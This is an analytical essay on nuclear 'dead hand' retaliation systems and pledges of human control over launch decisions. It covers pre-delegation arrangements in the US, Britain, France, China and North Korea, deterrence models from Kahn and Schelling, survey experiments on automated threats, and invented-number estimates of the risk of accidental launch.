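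It is less clear how long pre-delegation lasted and how many officers had the authority. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported in 1998 that the censored files suggested Kennedy and Johnson had continued Eisenhower's instructions. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that some elements still existed, and the Clinton White House declined to comment.

US presidents were willing to authorise the "almost automatic" use of nuclear weapons for defence, for instance against incoming bombers, according to the National Security Archive. This meant that officers could fire under standing instructions without asking anyone first, not that a machine would make the decision. The archive adds that presidents tried to prevent impulsive use in other circumstances, and issued the instructions partly to reduce the danger of a catastrophic strategic exchange.

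Pre-delegation was deployed, the highest of the four grades, and parts of it may still be in place. But the American pledges don't require the United States to give it up, because an officer with advance authority is still a human who decides after the attack.

### Sensors, rockets and aircraft

The United States also built most of the equipment that a dead hand would need. The Bomb Alarm System, which entered service in the early 1960s, had optical sensors around roughly a hundred cities, bases and radar stations. A sensor would detect the flash of a nuclear explosion and send a signal over telegraph lines before the blast destroyed the sensor. The signal would turn on a red light on a command post display, showing officers which place had been hit. As far as the public record shows, nobody connected the sensors to a launch system.

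An incident in November 1965 suggests why that was wise. A power failure blacked out much of the north-eastern United States, and the displays for the affected sensors should have turned yellow to show a fault. Because of wiring errors, two reportedly turned red, the signal for a nuclear explosion. The civilian agency in charge of emergency planning went on full alert, while the military apparently did not. The power failure had produced both a false report of nuclear explosions and a loss of communications, the combination that Perimeter's equipment treated as a sign of a successful attack.

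The Air Force could send launch orders through the Emergency Rocket Communications System, the American counterpart of Perimeter's command rockets. An early version used small rockets in Nebraska. From 1967, a few Minuteman missiles in Missouri carried the transmitters. A crew recorded the launch order in the transmitter and launched the missile, which broadcast the order to American forces during its flight.

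Missile crews who heard this system's broadcast still had to check that the order was genuine and turn their keys, whereas Perimeter's signal could bypass the crews. The United States retired the rockets in 1991, when it took the older Minuteman missiles off alert. That was three decades before the first pledge, so it did not give up the system because of the pledges.

Airborne command posts were the other American safeguard. From February 1961 to July 1990, Strategic Air Command always had at least one aircraft in the air carrying a general and a battle staff, ready to take over if its ground headquarters was destroyed. From 1967 the crew could also launch Minuteman missiles by radio if an attack had destroyed or cut off the underground launch centres. An American silo missile can therefore fly without its underground crew, as a Soviet one could, but the command comes from officers in an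 aircraft rather than from an unmanned rocket.

The United States is still paying to keep people alive and in contact during an attack. In 2024 the Air Force awarded a contract worth about $13 billion to replace the aircraft from which the president or a successor would command the forces in a nuclear war. The Navy is also replacing the aircraft that relay orders to submarines. Both programmes have contracts and budget lines, but no public budget, contract or programme office shows a comparable effort to launch weapons without people.

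### The 2019 proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) make the clearest American argument for automation in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, an article on a defence website. They argue that the existing nuclear command system may be too slow for a president to consider the evidence, choose a response and send the order. The United States designed it when Soviet missiles would have come from deep inside Soviet territory, which gave the president a reasonable chance to react. Hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and military uses of AI now shorten that time. Lowther and McGiffin suggest an AI system that would detect an attack and direct the forces according to decisions the president had made in advance.

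*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) summed up the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button, which fairly describes its most radical part. The president would choose the response before an attack, and nobody would decide afterwards whether the evidence justified it.

The Soviet name is partly misleading, because Lowther and McGiffin were mainly worried about having too little time to respond before the missiles arrived, whereas Perimeter waited for explosions. A machine that solved their problem would have to react to warnings from radars and satellites, which would expose it to false alarms that Perimeter would have ignored. An American system built for speed could therefore be more dangerous than Perimeter, even if its software were much better than anything the Soviet Union had.

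The argument also moves quickly from the command system being too slow to removing the human from it, although survivable submarines would also address the lack of time. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied within a month that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". He noted that the United States was already considering replacing every part of its nuclear forces, at a cost of about $1 trillion over three decades. That programme includes new submarines and missiles, which make the fear of a disarming first strike less plausible.

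Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected the idea at almost the same time. In September 2019 he said he strongly supported military AI but that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would hold back. The United States made its first pledge almost three years later, so the pledge matched what at least one senior officer had already said in public. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, who then commanded US nuclear forces, said AI should improve decisions about nuclear weapons but must never make them.

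Five years after the first article, Lowther and McGiffin restated their case in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks, citing China's nuclear expansion, Russian nuclear threats and North Korea's growing arsenal. They now described their original idea as an "artificial intelligence-enabled" command system that would "partially address" the problem of whether a president could decide in time. The proposal is milder than the title suggests, because a system that helps a president decide is not a dead hand.

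Their articles are evidence of a future option, the lowest grade of cost, but not that officials studied a design or that anyone paid for one. Air University, the Air Force's own university, has a copy of the 2019 article on its website, titled *America Needs a Dead Hand*, but a military university publishes many ideas that the Air Force doesn't adopt. Shanahan and Cotton rejected a principle in public speeches, but no released document shows them or anyone else rejecting a specific design, the way Akhromeyev rejected Surikov's trigger.

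### Britain's letters of last resort

Britain prepares for the possible death of its government by having the prime minister write letters. Officials tell each new prime minister what an attack with Trident missiles would do. The prime minister then writes four identical letters by hand, one for the commander of each missile submarine. Each letter is kept on board in a safe inside another safe. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

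The letters are for use only when every other arrangement has failed. Normally the prime minister would give the order to fire. If the prime minister were dead, one of the deputies they had secretly named could give it. The naval headquarters at Northwood, near London, would relay the order to the submarine, where officers would check that it was genuine.

If the submarine stopped receiving messages, its commander would have to work out whether Britain still had a government. The full list of tests is secret, but one is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. The commander would open the safes and read the letter only after concluding that the state no longer existed.

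Former officials and historians have described four likely instructions from the prime minister to the commander: to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use the commander's own judgement, or to join an allied navy, such as the American or Australian one. The crew could carry out any of these because it needs no code from London to fire. With no lock to prevent an unauthorised launch, the safeguard is the officers' discipline.

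Radio silence is as ambiguous for a British submarine commander as it was for Perimeter's equipment. But the commander can reduce the uncertainty by listening for hours or days, since an enemy can't easily find the submarine. Because its submarines are survivable, Britain can use a slow procedure with a person in charge.

The letters resemble a dead hand in that a leader chooses the response in advance. But the letter might forbid retaliation, and the commander still has to decide that the conditions for opening it exist. The crew can also refuse. None of the British pledges requires a change to this system, and no public record suggests that Britain studied an automatic alternative. Britain also relied on people in the early 1960s, when bombers carried its nuclear weapons. The head of Bomber Command reportedly had authority to retaliate if nuclear weapons had hit the country and he could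 not reach the government.

### France's undisclosed succession

France has explained much less about what would happen if the president were dead. Article 7 of the constitution passes most presidential powers to the president of the Senate if the office falls vacant, and to the government if the Senate's president can't serve either. The same rule applies if the president is alive but unable to act, once the Constitutional Council has confirmed the incapacity. This procedure is designed for illness, resignation and ordinary deaths, and a missile from a nearby submarine could arrive before the council had met.

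French governments have presumably made faster arrangements for nuclear war, but they haven't said who would receive the authority to launch, or whether their submarine commanders carry letters like the British ones. The secrecy may be deliberate, because an enemy who knew the name and location of the next person in line could plan to kill that person too.

The equipment France has disclosed is for sending orders. From the late 1980s to 2001, France operated four Astarté aircraft, which carried long-wave radio transmitters to reach submarines if an attack had destroyed the ground stations. A later system, Syderec (short for the French for "last-resort system"), did a similar job. Both were designed on the assumption that someone would still be alive to give an order. But they are weak evidence about who or what would decide to retaliate, since the same radio could transmit a message from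 a president or a computer.

France has had a missile submarine at sea continuously since the early 1970s, so, like Britain, it has had little need for a fast automatic trigger. No public French document proposes one, which suggests that France gives up only a future option by promising human control.

### China's move towards launch on warning

For most of its nuclear history, China could not have built a dead hand without changing how it stored its weapons. It kept most warheads in central storage, away from the missiles. After an attack, a machine might have sent soldiers an order, but they would still have had to bring the warheads and missiles together before anyone could launch.

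China is now moving towards a faster response. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the army's Academy of Military Science, said in its 2013 edition that China could launch a nuclear counterattack once it was certain that enemy missiles were on the way, before they landed. The Pentagon calls this posture "early warning counterstrike". Since 2013 China has built three large fields of missile silos and put early-warning satellites into orbit, and Russia has helped it with an early-warning system. Independent analysts believe that China now keeps some warheads on missiles in peacetime.

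None of this is automatic launch, because a leader still makes the decision. Launch on warning does require rapid processing of satellite and radar data, and Chinese engineers have published a good deal on such problems. No known official Chinese text proposes letting a machine decide to launch. The technical literature does not seem to either, although much of it is available only in Chinese and researchers outside China have examined only part of it.

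So China's pledge, too, seems to rule out only a future option, but that option is becoming more practical. When Xi affirmed human control in Lima in 2024, China was acquiring the sensors, silos and ready missiles that an automatic system would need, and it faced fewer technical obstacles than it would have twenty years earlier. The pledge may therefore come to rule out more than it did when Xi made it, though China has shown no sign of wanting such a system.

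### North Korea's "automatic" strike

North Korea is the only nuclear-armed state known to have written an automatic response into a published law. The law of September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole authority over nuclear weapons. *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022) reported that the automatic strike is to follow an "operation plan decided in advance". The targets would include the origin of the attack and the enemy's command.

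Press reports in May 2026 confused this law with the country's new constitution. The Financial Express' *What is North Korea’s new Constitution amendment on ‘automatic’ nuclear response* claimed that the constitution now required an automatic strike, but it quoted a sentence from Article 3 of the nuclear law. The headline of Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* made a similar claim, but the article distinguished between the two texts. The constitution adds Article 89, which gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate authority to use them to the state's nuclear command organisation.

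The delegation is optional. The translation in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) says that Kim "may" delegate, although the accompanying analysis says "should". 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) also has "may". Both rely on a version that the South Korean government released in May. North Korea put the full text online in November, according to Reddy's *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (2026), and Cole cites a South Korean newspaper's finding that it agrees with the earlier version.

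North Korea adopted the automatic clause more than three years before the attack on Iran's leadership, so the common explanation that the attack prompted it is wrong. When Kim presented the law in 2022, he named South Korea's "Kill Chain", a plan for pre-emptive strikes on the North's missiles and possibly its leaders. The attack on Iran might explain the new article on delegation, which the assembly adopted in March 2026, a few weeks after the killing of Iran's supreme leader. But according to 38 North, even this article probably just publishes arrangements that had existed for years.

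The best argument that "automatic" refers to a machine comes from Lee Sangkyu, a researcher at the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, in APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*. He thinks it goes too far to infer from the clause that Kim had delegated his authority. He reads it as describing something like Perimeter, which he says launches its command rocket automatically when the leadership comes under attack. He doesn't claim that North Korea has such a system, but he expects it to try to build one in the long term if its technology allows.

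Lee's comparison is weaker than it looks. Perimeter probably had a crew that had to fire the rockets, so a faithful North Korean copy would still leave the last step to officers. Lee also wrote before North Korea's constitution mentioned delegation, and that mention makes the reading he called excessive more likely.

Ankit Panda, a specialist on North Korea's nuclear forces, read the clause differently. He told Smith (2022), in *Analysis-Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law*, that a technical system was unlikely for the time being and that he expected "organizational steps" instead. For example, a senior party official might confirm Kim's death, which would release the weapons. In 19FortyFive's *North Korea Showcases to the World Its Dangerous Nuclear Weapons Strategy*, Panda argued that the clause was a message to Washington and Seoul that killing Kim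 or cutting his communications would not spare them retaliation. The clause can serve that purpose without an automated system.

The wording of the law supports Panda. It calls for the strike when the command system is "placed in danger". A sensor can register an explosion or a broken link, but someone has to judge whether the command system is in danger, and it might be in danger before any bomb has fallen. An "operation plan decided in advance" also sounds more like instructions for officers than a computer program, although it could be either.

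A third possibility is a recorded launch order that Kim could send if he feared an imminent attack might remove him from command. In *North Korean Nuclear Command and Control*, a study finished a month before the law, Smith and Bernstein (2022) called this "automaticity" and referred to the order as the "button on Kim's desk". Kim would make the decision himself, and the units would carry out a fixed plan. The weakness is that he would have to press the button before he was killed or cut off.

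Smith and Bernstein also explain why the choice is hard for Kim. Pre-delegation would make retaliation more certain, but it requires him to trust his generals, whom he replaces unusually often. Naming a political successor might create a rival. A leader this distrustful of his subordinates has a strong motive to prefer an automatic system. But North Korea has poor early warning, and Smith and Bernstein think a leader who wanted tight personal control would probably store warheads and missiles separately, under different organisations, so people would have to assemble the weapons before any automatic system could launch them.

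"Automatic" in North Korea's 2022 law most likely means a standing order. If officers carry it out, the arrangement might meet the Lima wording, depending on whether they are free to decide or must fire as soon as they learn that Kim is dead. A human-control pledge would still weaken a threat that North Korea deliberately wrote into law. The four pledging states have no comparable law.

### How much the missing records can prove

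The American record is the fullest, and it shows how long a government can keep such arrangements secret. The National Security Archive requested a set of Eisenhower's pre-delegation documents in 1993 and received some of them in April 2001, after an appeal. By then the documents were more than forty years old, and officials had already released censored versions of similar papers. Papers from any American study of an automatic trigger in the mid-1980s, when the Soviet military apparently rejected its own, would only now be reaching that age.

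A funded programme would have been harder to hide than a study. It would have needed contractors, test equipment and several years of funding, and some of the engineers would probably have talked. The Soviet trigger became known in the West because Surikov described it to an American interviewer within two years of the Soviet collapse. No American engineer seems to have given a similar account, although former officers have written freely about command aircraft, rocket transmitters and launch procedures. The United States therefore very probably never deployed a dead hand and probably never funded one, but it may well have considered and rejected the idea in a classified paper.

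The evidence from the other three countries is weaker. Much of what the public knows about Britain's letters comes from interviews with former prime ministers and officials, not from released instructions. French law permanently closes archives that could help someone make, use or locate nuclear weapons, which might well include records of how a launch order works. China has no independent body that can force the release of military documents. Historians have found more about American plans partly because American law lets them request government records, so the longer American list is weak evidence that the United States considered more options than China did.

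## What would a state gain or risk by automating retaliation?

A state loses little by giving up automatic retaliation if automation would have done little for it. Supporters claim that automation makes the threat to strike back more believable. Some Soviet veterans say that guaranteed retaliation also lets nervous leaders wait instead of firing at the first warning. A state would have to weigh these benefits against the risk of launching when nobody has attacked.

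### The appeal of an irreversible threat

By the time a state has to retaliate, deterrence has already failed, and firing back can't undo the damage. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn saw that this could make the threat to retaliate unconvincing. *Herman Kahn*, a selection from his books (Wohlstetter, 2010), quotes his view that a president whose anger had cooled might see less sense in revenge than in making the best of a bad situation. An attacker might risk a strike if it expected a president to reconsider in this way, which a machine would not do.

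*Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Kahn, 2014), a magazine reprint of a passage Kahn published in 1960, describes an extreme form of automated retaliation. Kahn imagined a device, costing perhaps $10 billion and buried thousands of feet underground, whose only function was to destroy all human life. Hundreds of sensors across the United States would feed a computer, which would set off the device if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. Leaving aside problems such as coding errors, the device seemed to Kahn the ideal deterrent to a direct attack, because any Soviet leader who ordered one would die along with his people.

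Kahn then rejected the Doomsday Machine because it could not be controlled. He wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, hard to set off by accident and controllable. If deterrence failed for any reason, the machine would kill everyone before anybody could intervene.

A dead hand connected to an ordinary arsenal is closer to another of Kahn's inventions, the Homicide Pact Machine. With this machine, a nuclear attack would automatically result in the destruction of both countries, but not the whole world. Kahn thought it had many of the Doomsday Machine's drawbacks in a milder form. It worried him that some people no longer found the idea bizarre.

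Kahn had also feared that some colonel would draw up an official requirement for a Doomsday Machine, but he was surprised that people unanimously thought it unacceptable. American officials would apparently have given up nothing they wanted by promising in 1960 never to build one. But Kahn thought the main reason, apart from moral and political revulsion, was that both superpowers were fairly content with the world as it was. He thought other countries might one day be rich enough to build advanced weapons and still desperate or ambitious enough to gamble everything.

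In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter on making threats believable, the economist Thomas Schelling explains more generally why a state might want to give up its own choices. He gives the example of an army that burns the bridge behind it. An enemy who expects the army to retreat may keep advancing, but once the bridge is gone he has to assume that it will fight. This works only if the enemy understands the arrangement and can control his own actions.

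Schelling didn't want the United States to rely on automatic threats. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically", and Khrushchev's colleagues repeated "automatically". Schelling accepted that such displays could impress people. But he thought a responsible government could hardly go on looking impetuous, and that a country spending $50 billion a year on defence should be able to arrange something better.

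He also distinguished threats to defend one's own country, which are easy to believe, from threats to fight for someone else's. A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack on one's own cities is clearly of the first kind. Kahn's cool-headed president might decide against retaliating, but an attacker who counted on that would be risking its own cities. An attacker has much better reason to doubt that the victim will still be *able* to retaliate, and the benefit of automation depends mostly on how justified that doubt is.

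### How much would automation add?

The benefit of automating retaliation differs between states, as a simple model with invented numbers shows. In the model, an attacker holds back if the chance of retaliation, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the gain from attacking. If the loss is twice the gain, the attacker holds back whenever the chance of retaliation is above 0.5.

For a state with missile submarines that an enemy can't find, automation might raise the chance of retaliating from 0.95 to 0.99. Both figures are far above 0.5, so the attacker would have held back anyway. A state with vulnerable command posts might have only a 0.4 chance of getting a launch order through after an attack. If automation raises that chance to 0.9, an attacker who would have struck now holds back.

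ChinaTalk's podcast discussion *Nukes and AI* applies a similar distinction to real countries, arguing that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command but the United States doesn't. The model only partly supports this. Russian leaders have less warning time than American ones, but Russia has missile submarines and mobile launchers, so its chance of retaliating without automation may already be well above 0.5.

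Even for the vulnerable state, the benefit comes from having a backup, which could have a crew. In the example, the automatic backup raises the chance of retaliation by 0.5, to 0.9. If a bunker crew had to fire it and would do so only half the time, it would raise the chance by 0.25, to 0.65, which is still enough to deter the attacker. Removing the crew would matter only against an attacker who would accept a 0.65 chance of retaliation but not a 0.9 chance.

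The threshold of 0.5 also favors the case for automation, because an attacker could lose far more than twice what it gained if the other side retaliated with nuclear weapons. If the loss were twenty times the gain, a 0.05 chance of retaliation would be enough to deter an attack, and the vulnerable state would be safe without any backup. According to Wohlstetter, Kahn thought that a small risk of utter destruction might deter nations better than the certainty of lesser damage. A threshold near 0.5 is most plausible in a severe crisis, when a leader who believes that war is coming anyway may see a first strike as a way to limit the damage.

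Schelling (1980) derived a similar condition in *The Strategy of Conflict*. In his version, an opponent gets 0 by complying, gains 1 by defying the threat and going unpunished, and loses X by defying it and being punished. The threat works if the chance of punishment is greater than 1/(1 + X), which is again 0.5 when X is 1.

He then added the risk of accidentally punishing an opponent who has complied, as when a watchdog bites an innocent passer-by. He assumed that this risk rises in proportion to the chance of deliberate punishment. The best threat then barely exceeds the threshold, because any further increase adds danger without changing the opponent's choice. On that assumption, the submarine state would be worse off if it raised its chance of retaliation from 0.95 to 0.99.

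Schelling's model also has an upper limit, which depends on how much the threatening state would suffer from an accident. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the accident risk is one hundredth of the chance of punishment, so that a threat at the 0.5 threshold carries an accident risk of 0.005. The threat is worth making only if the harm to the state from an accident would be less than 199 times what it gains when the threat works. A state trying to prevent its own destruction easily meets this condition, because an accidental war could hardly be worse than the attack it fears. A state using the same threat to win a small piece of territory might not meet it.

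### Automated threats in three survey experiments

No country has ever had to carry out nuclear retaliation, so direct evidence about automated threats has to come from hypothetical cases. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), first circulated in May 2025 as *Out of the Loop Again*, reports three survey experiments in Britain. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia. Schwartz and Horowitz chose "at least one" because, as *Out of the Loop Again* explains, people might not have believed a threat to launch a massive barrage.

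Participants read one of two main versions. In one, Putin had given the order but humans remained in control. In the other, Russian AI systems would launch automatically if they detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and in the automated version the system was also switched on.

In the first experiment, in September 2023, Schwartz and Horowitz showed each of 800 members of the public one version. Compared with those who read the other version, people who read about the automated threat thought Russia was about 12 percentage points more likely to use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed Putin's line. About 20 per cent of them strongly opposed crossing it, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other group. They also thought Russia was over 13 points more likely to use a nuclear weapon by mistake.

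The first experiment told participants outright that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that statement from the second experiment, which they ran in February 2024 with about 1,060 participants. People still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

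The third experiment, in October 2024, involved 117 members of the British Parliament. Because the sample was small, each MP saw both versions in random order. The MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. But they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both cases, and they didn't consider an accident significantly more likely with the automated system.

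The MPs became more willing to back down without believing that a nuclear attack had become more likely, so greater credibility can't easily explain their answers. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when nobody could bargain with the decision-maker, or that they expected voters to accept a retreat more readily. The MPs may also have noticed what differed between the two versions and guessed what the researchers expected, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research supporting this kind of design. Because they found no effect on credibility, they conclude that the incentive to automate is "somewhat limited".

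The experiments also test a different threat from the one Perimeter was built to carry out. In them, Putin threatens to use nuclear weapons first, against conventional forces, to keep territory he has taken. This threat resembles Kahn's Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, which would punish the Soviet Union for breaking any rule on a published list. Kahn expected the Soviets to build their own machine in response, and the first rule on each list would probably forbid the other side's machine.

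Schwartz and Horowitz worry most about such offensive uses, which they also discuss in a shorter War on the Rocks article, *When the world's at stake*. Their results are reasonable evidence that automation could strengthen a threat when the other side doubts the leader's will to carry it out, but weaker evidence about retaliation for a nuclear attack, where few people doubt that will. The participants also learned that the system existed and was on, which a real adversary might not know.

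### A secret system and a patient leader

A retaliatory system can't deter an enemy who has never heard of it. The title character of the film *Dr. Strangelove* makes this objection to a secret Soviet doomsday machine, and it applies to Perimeter, which the Soviet Union did not announce. In Schelling's theory, too, a commitment can fail because the other side never learned of it or didn't believe it. He also saw that a state might keep quiet because evidence that a threat is real may help the enemy defeat it. If Moscow had revealed enough to prove that Perimeter worked, it might have shown American planners which bunkers and antennas to destroy.

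In the invented example, the attacker's decision depends on its estimate of the chance of retaliation, not the true chance. An attacker unaware of the backup would estimate 0.4 and strike, and the backup would then retaliate without having deterred anyone. If the attacker thought there was more than a one-in-five chance of a backup that works as described, its estimate would rise above 0.5 and it would hold back. A rumour or a successful bluff could therefore be enough to deter it. American intelligence tracked Perimeter's 1984 exercise without at first noticing anything unusual, so the system probably added little to deterrence in its early years.

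Yarynich and the engineer Alexander Zheleznyakov gave the journalist Nicholas Thompson another reason for building Perimeter, which applies even if the enemy doesn't know about it. They said that assured revenge would keep Soviet leaders from launching too early. Barrett makes the same argument in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a 2016 paper for the American research organisation RAND, drawing on Thompson, Blair and Hoffman. He writes that the most important audience for Perimeter may have been Russian generals, who would accept it as an alternative to striking first or launching on warning.

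A leader who switches Perimeter on during an alarm that may be false can wait and still expect the Soviet Union to retaliate if the attack turns out to be real. He gains nothing by telling the Americans about the system, but he and his generals have to trust it.

The argument makes sense, but there is little evidence that it guided Soviet planners. That evidence comes from a few overlapping sources, some of whom helped build Soviet military systems and would naturally prefer to have built something that prevented war. The history of the command rockets gives a simpler original motive, the fear that an enemy would jam the ordinary communication links. No Soviet witness whose testimony is public describes a leader who held back during a real alarm because he had Perimeter. A calming effect may have been a purpose from the start or a benefit that people recognised later.

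Perimeter also protects the launch order better than it protects the missiles. A leader who expects an attack to destroy most of his silos still has a reason to fire before it arrives, even if his communication links would survive. Barrett reports that some Russian analysts prefer launch on warning because Russian forces might not survive a disarming first strike. Perimeter only partly reassures a leader who shares that fear, and survivable submarines or mobile missiles would reassure him more.

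The argument also does not require a fully automatic "dead hand", because a leader can wait as long as he trusts the officers in the bunker to retaliate. He would need a crewless system only if he suspected they would refuse, hesitate or die before acting.

### The chance of launching by mistake

A second set of invented numbers illustrates the risk. Suppose that in any year there is a 0.01 chance that leaders switch the system on. Once it is on, there is a 0.01 chance that its sensors falsely detect a nuclear attack. If they do, there is a 0.05 chance that the links to the leadership are also down, and then a 0.5 chance that the crew launches. An unwanted launch requires all four events, so the yearly risk is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5 in a million, which averages one launch in 400,000 years.

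Removing the crew takes the last number out of the calculation and doubles the risk, to 5 in a million. Other changes would raise the risk more. The 0.05 figure for lost links assumes that they fail for reasons mostly unrelated to the sensors. If one event can both trigger the sensors and cut the links, the figure might be 0.5, and the risk would rise tenfold. If leaders left the system on all year, the risk would rise at least a hundredfold, because the first number would become 1 and the sensors would have more time to go wrong.

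| Invented case | Yearly risk with a crew | Yearly risk without a crew |
|---|---|---|
| Switched on only in a crisis, failures mostly separate | 2.5 in a million | 5 in a million |
| One event can trigger the sensors and cut the links | 25 in a million | 50 in a million |
| Left on all year, failures mostly separate | At least 250 in a million | At least 500 in a million |

These risks are small compared with those Kahn discussed. Wohlstetter reports that most people chose a system vulnerable to a clever attack but safe from accidents over an invulnerable one with a one per cent risk of accidental war. If that one per cent was yearly, it was 4,000 times the risk in the first case. People might accept a much smaller risk, but no one outside the Russian command knows the real numbers well enough to say which case is closest to Perimeter.

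Barrett analysed the same danger with a fault tree, a diagram that starts with a disaster and works down through the events that could cause it. An analyst multiplies the probabilities of events that must all happen, and adds them, as an approximation, when any one event would be enough. Barrett's tree starts with a Russian nuclear launch after false signs of an American attack. Below that are a working system, a crisis, the decision to switch the system on, a false detection together with lost communication links, and an operator who lets the launch proceed.

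The tree covers the four events in the calculation and adds the condition that a working system exists. That was reasonable to question in 2016 because Western analysts disagreed about how much of the system Moscow had deployed. Barrett gives no probabilities for the tree but explains what might cause each failure. A meteor or a terrorist's nuclear bomb near Moscow could look like an American strike, while a cyberattack, other criminal activity or a technical accident could bring down the links at about the same time.

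Meteors probably pose only a minor risk of triggering Perimeter by mistake. Barrett cites an estimate that about eight a year explode with the energy of at least a kiloton of TNT, and American satellites initially registered one over the Pacific in 1990 as a possible nuclear event. If these explosions were spread evenly over the globe, one would occur within 100 kilometres of Moscow about every 2,000 years. To trigger a launch, it would also have to occur while the system was on and the communication links were down, and it wouldn't produce the radioactivity that some of Perimeter's sensors reportedly measure.

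A nuclear explosion in Moscow is a more serious problem because the sensors would be detecting a real blast. In Barrett's scenario, leaders have already switched the system on during a crisis. Terrorists then set off a bomb near Washington, and two minutes later another explodes in the Moscow region. The second blast triggers the sensors and cuts the bunker's links to headquarters. The officer inside has felt that explosion but doesn't know about the one near Washington, and has an hour to decide whether to launch at the United States.

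In this invented case, one event causes both failures. Barrett's tree doesn't list the blast among the causes of lost links, and it treats the timing of the two failures as a separate condition. Anyone who filled in the tree with independent probabilities would therefore underestimate the risk in Barrett's own scenario.

The officer's judgement might also help less in such a case, because the evidence would be so convincing. A crew helps most when its members can notice something the sensors miss. If the officer's probability of launching were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the yearly risk with a crew would rise from 25 to 45 in a million, close to the 50 in a million without one.

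An attack by another country could cause the same error. Barrett thinks a Chinese attack would be especially dangerous, since it would probably combine explosions with attacks on communications. American weapons could add to the danger even if no one used them, because an officer who knows that the United States has cyberweapons or electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics, may be quicker to blame it for a communications failure. Barrett suggests that the United States consider not developing pulse weapons that seem aimed at Russian command links.

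He also reports the view that Perimeter might be less dangerous than launch on warning and so lower the overall risk of war. With the invented numbers, leaders in the first case accept a 1-in-4,000 chance of a mistaken launch each time they switch on the crewed system. Suppose one crisis in ten also brings a convincing false warning of a missile attack. Perimeter then makes war less likely if it lowers the chance that the leader responds to such a warning by launching at once by more than 0.25 percentage points, for example from 5 per cent to below 4.75 per cent. If one event can cause both failures, the reduction has to be more than 2.5 percentage points with a crew and 5 without one.

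A crewed backup could therefore make war less likely even if it calmed leaders only slightly. An uncrewed one would have to calm them twice as much to do so, and a leader who already trusted his officers would have no reason to feel any calmer. Leaders who felt safer might also take more risks and have more crises, which would make both systems more dangerous than estimated here.

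## At what point would a human-control promise cost something?

A promise of human control would require the nuclear powers to give up something they value if it limited the systems used before the launch decision. An automatic trigger adds little for a state whose forces can survive an attack, so giving it up is easy. Software that detects a launch sooner, combines intelligence from many sources or prepares strike options is much more attractive to commanders, and a promise that covers only the launch decision leaves them free to use it.

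### What governments say they are building

The United States has disclosed the most. In 2024 General Cotton, then commander of US nuclear forces, said AI could automate data collection and processing in nuclear command systems and speed up sharing with allies (Saltini, 2025, *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*). He also saw potential for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities" (quoted in Kimball).

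Cotton's successor, Richard Correll, told Congress in March 2026 that AI was now integral to the command's mission. He linked it to a Pentagon initiative to create an "AI-first" workforce, so he may have meant analysts' everyday software as much as anything related to missile warning. The command also has non-nuclear duties, so his statement shows that the headquarters of the American nuclear forces uses AI, but not for which tasks. Neither commander named a budget line or a contract in these remarks, so they are evidence of use and intent rather than of a particular funded programme.

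The other four governments have disclosed less. Britain has confirmed only that research continues. China mentions better early warning and command systems in its November 2025 white paper, but the published excerpts don't connect them with AI. Russia's known statements from 2025 and 2026 set out principles but name no AI project in its warning or command systems. France joined Britain and the United States in October 2025 in complaining that a UN draft included too little about AI's potential benefits, which suggests interest in the technology but doesn't reveal a plan.

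Experts fill the gaps by inference. Saltini infers from each state's nuclear posture and ageing equipment where AI would be most useful to it, and acknowledges that some speculation is inevitable. She expects the five powers to want AI that checks possible missile launches before leaders hear of them, searches satellite images for launch preparations, distinguishes between types of attack and compares possible responses. Nuclear forces have used simpler software since the Cold War, for example to guide missiles and plan the logistics of launch orders. That software followed rules people had written, whereas newer AI learns patterns from examples, and its designers often can't explain how it reached a particular answer.

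Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, goes further, writing that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put AI into nuclear command and control. He may be right, but he names no programme in any of them. The official record supports a narrower claim, that American commanders already use AI for analysis and want more of it.

### How software can shape a human decision

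Even a president with sole authority to order a launch learns about an attack secondhand. Sensors pick up heat or radar echoes, software sorts the signals, officers judge whether they indicate an attack, and advisers present the possible responses. If software also did most of the judging and presenting, the president would still decide whether to launch, but nearly everything he knew about the attack would come from the software.

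An example with invented numbers shows how much the design matters. Suppose satellites falsely report an attack in one crisis out of 100, and radars do the same for unrelated reasons. An officer who believes an alarm only when both report an attack will be fooled in one crisis out of 10,000. Suppose instead that a program combines the two sources and shows the officer only its conclusion. If the program wrongly reports that both sources show an attack in one crisis out of 1,000, the officer will be fooled about eleven times as often.

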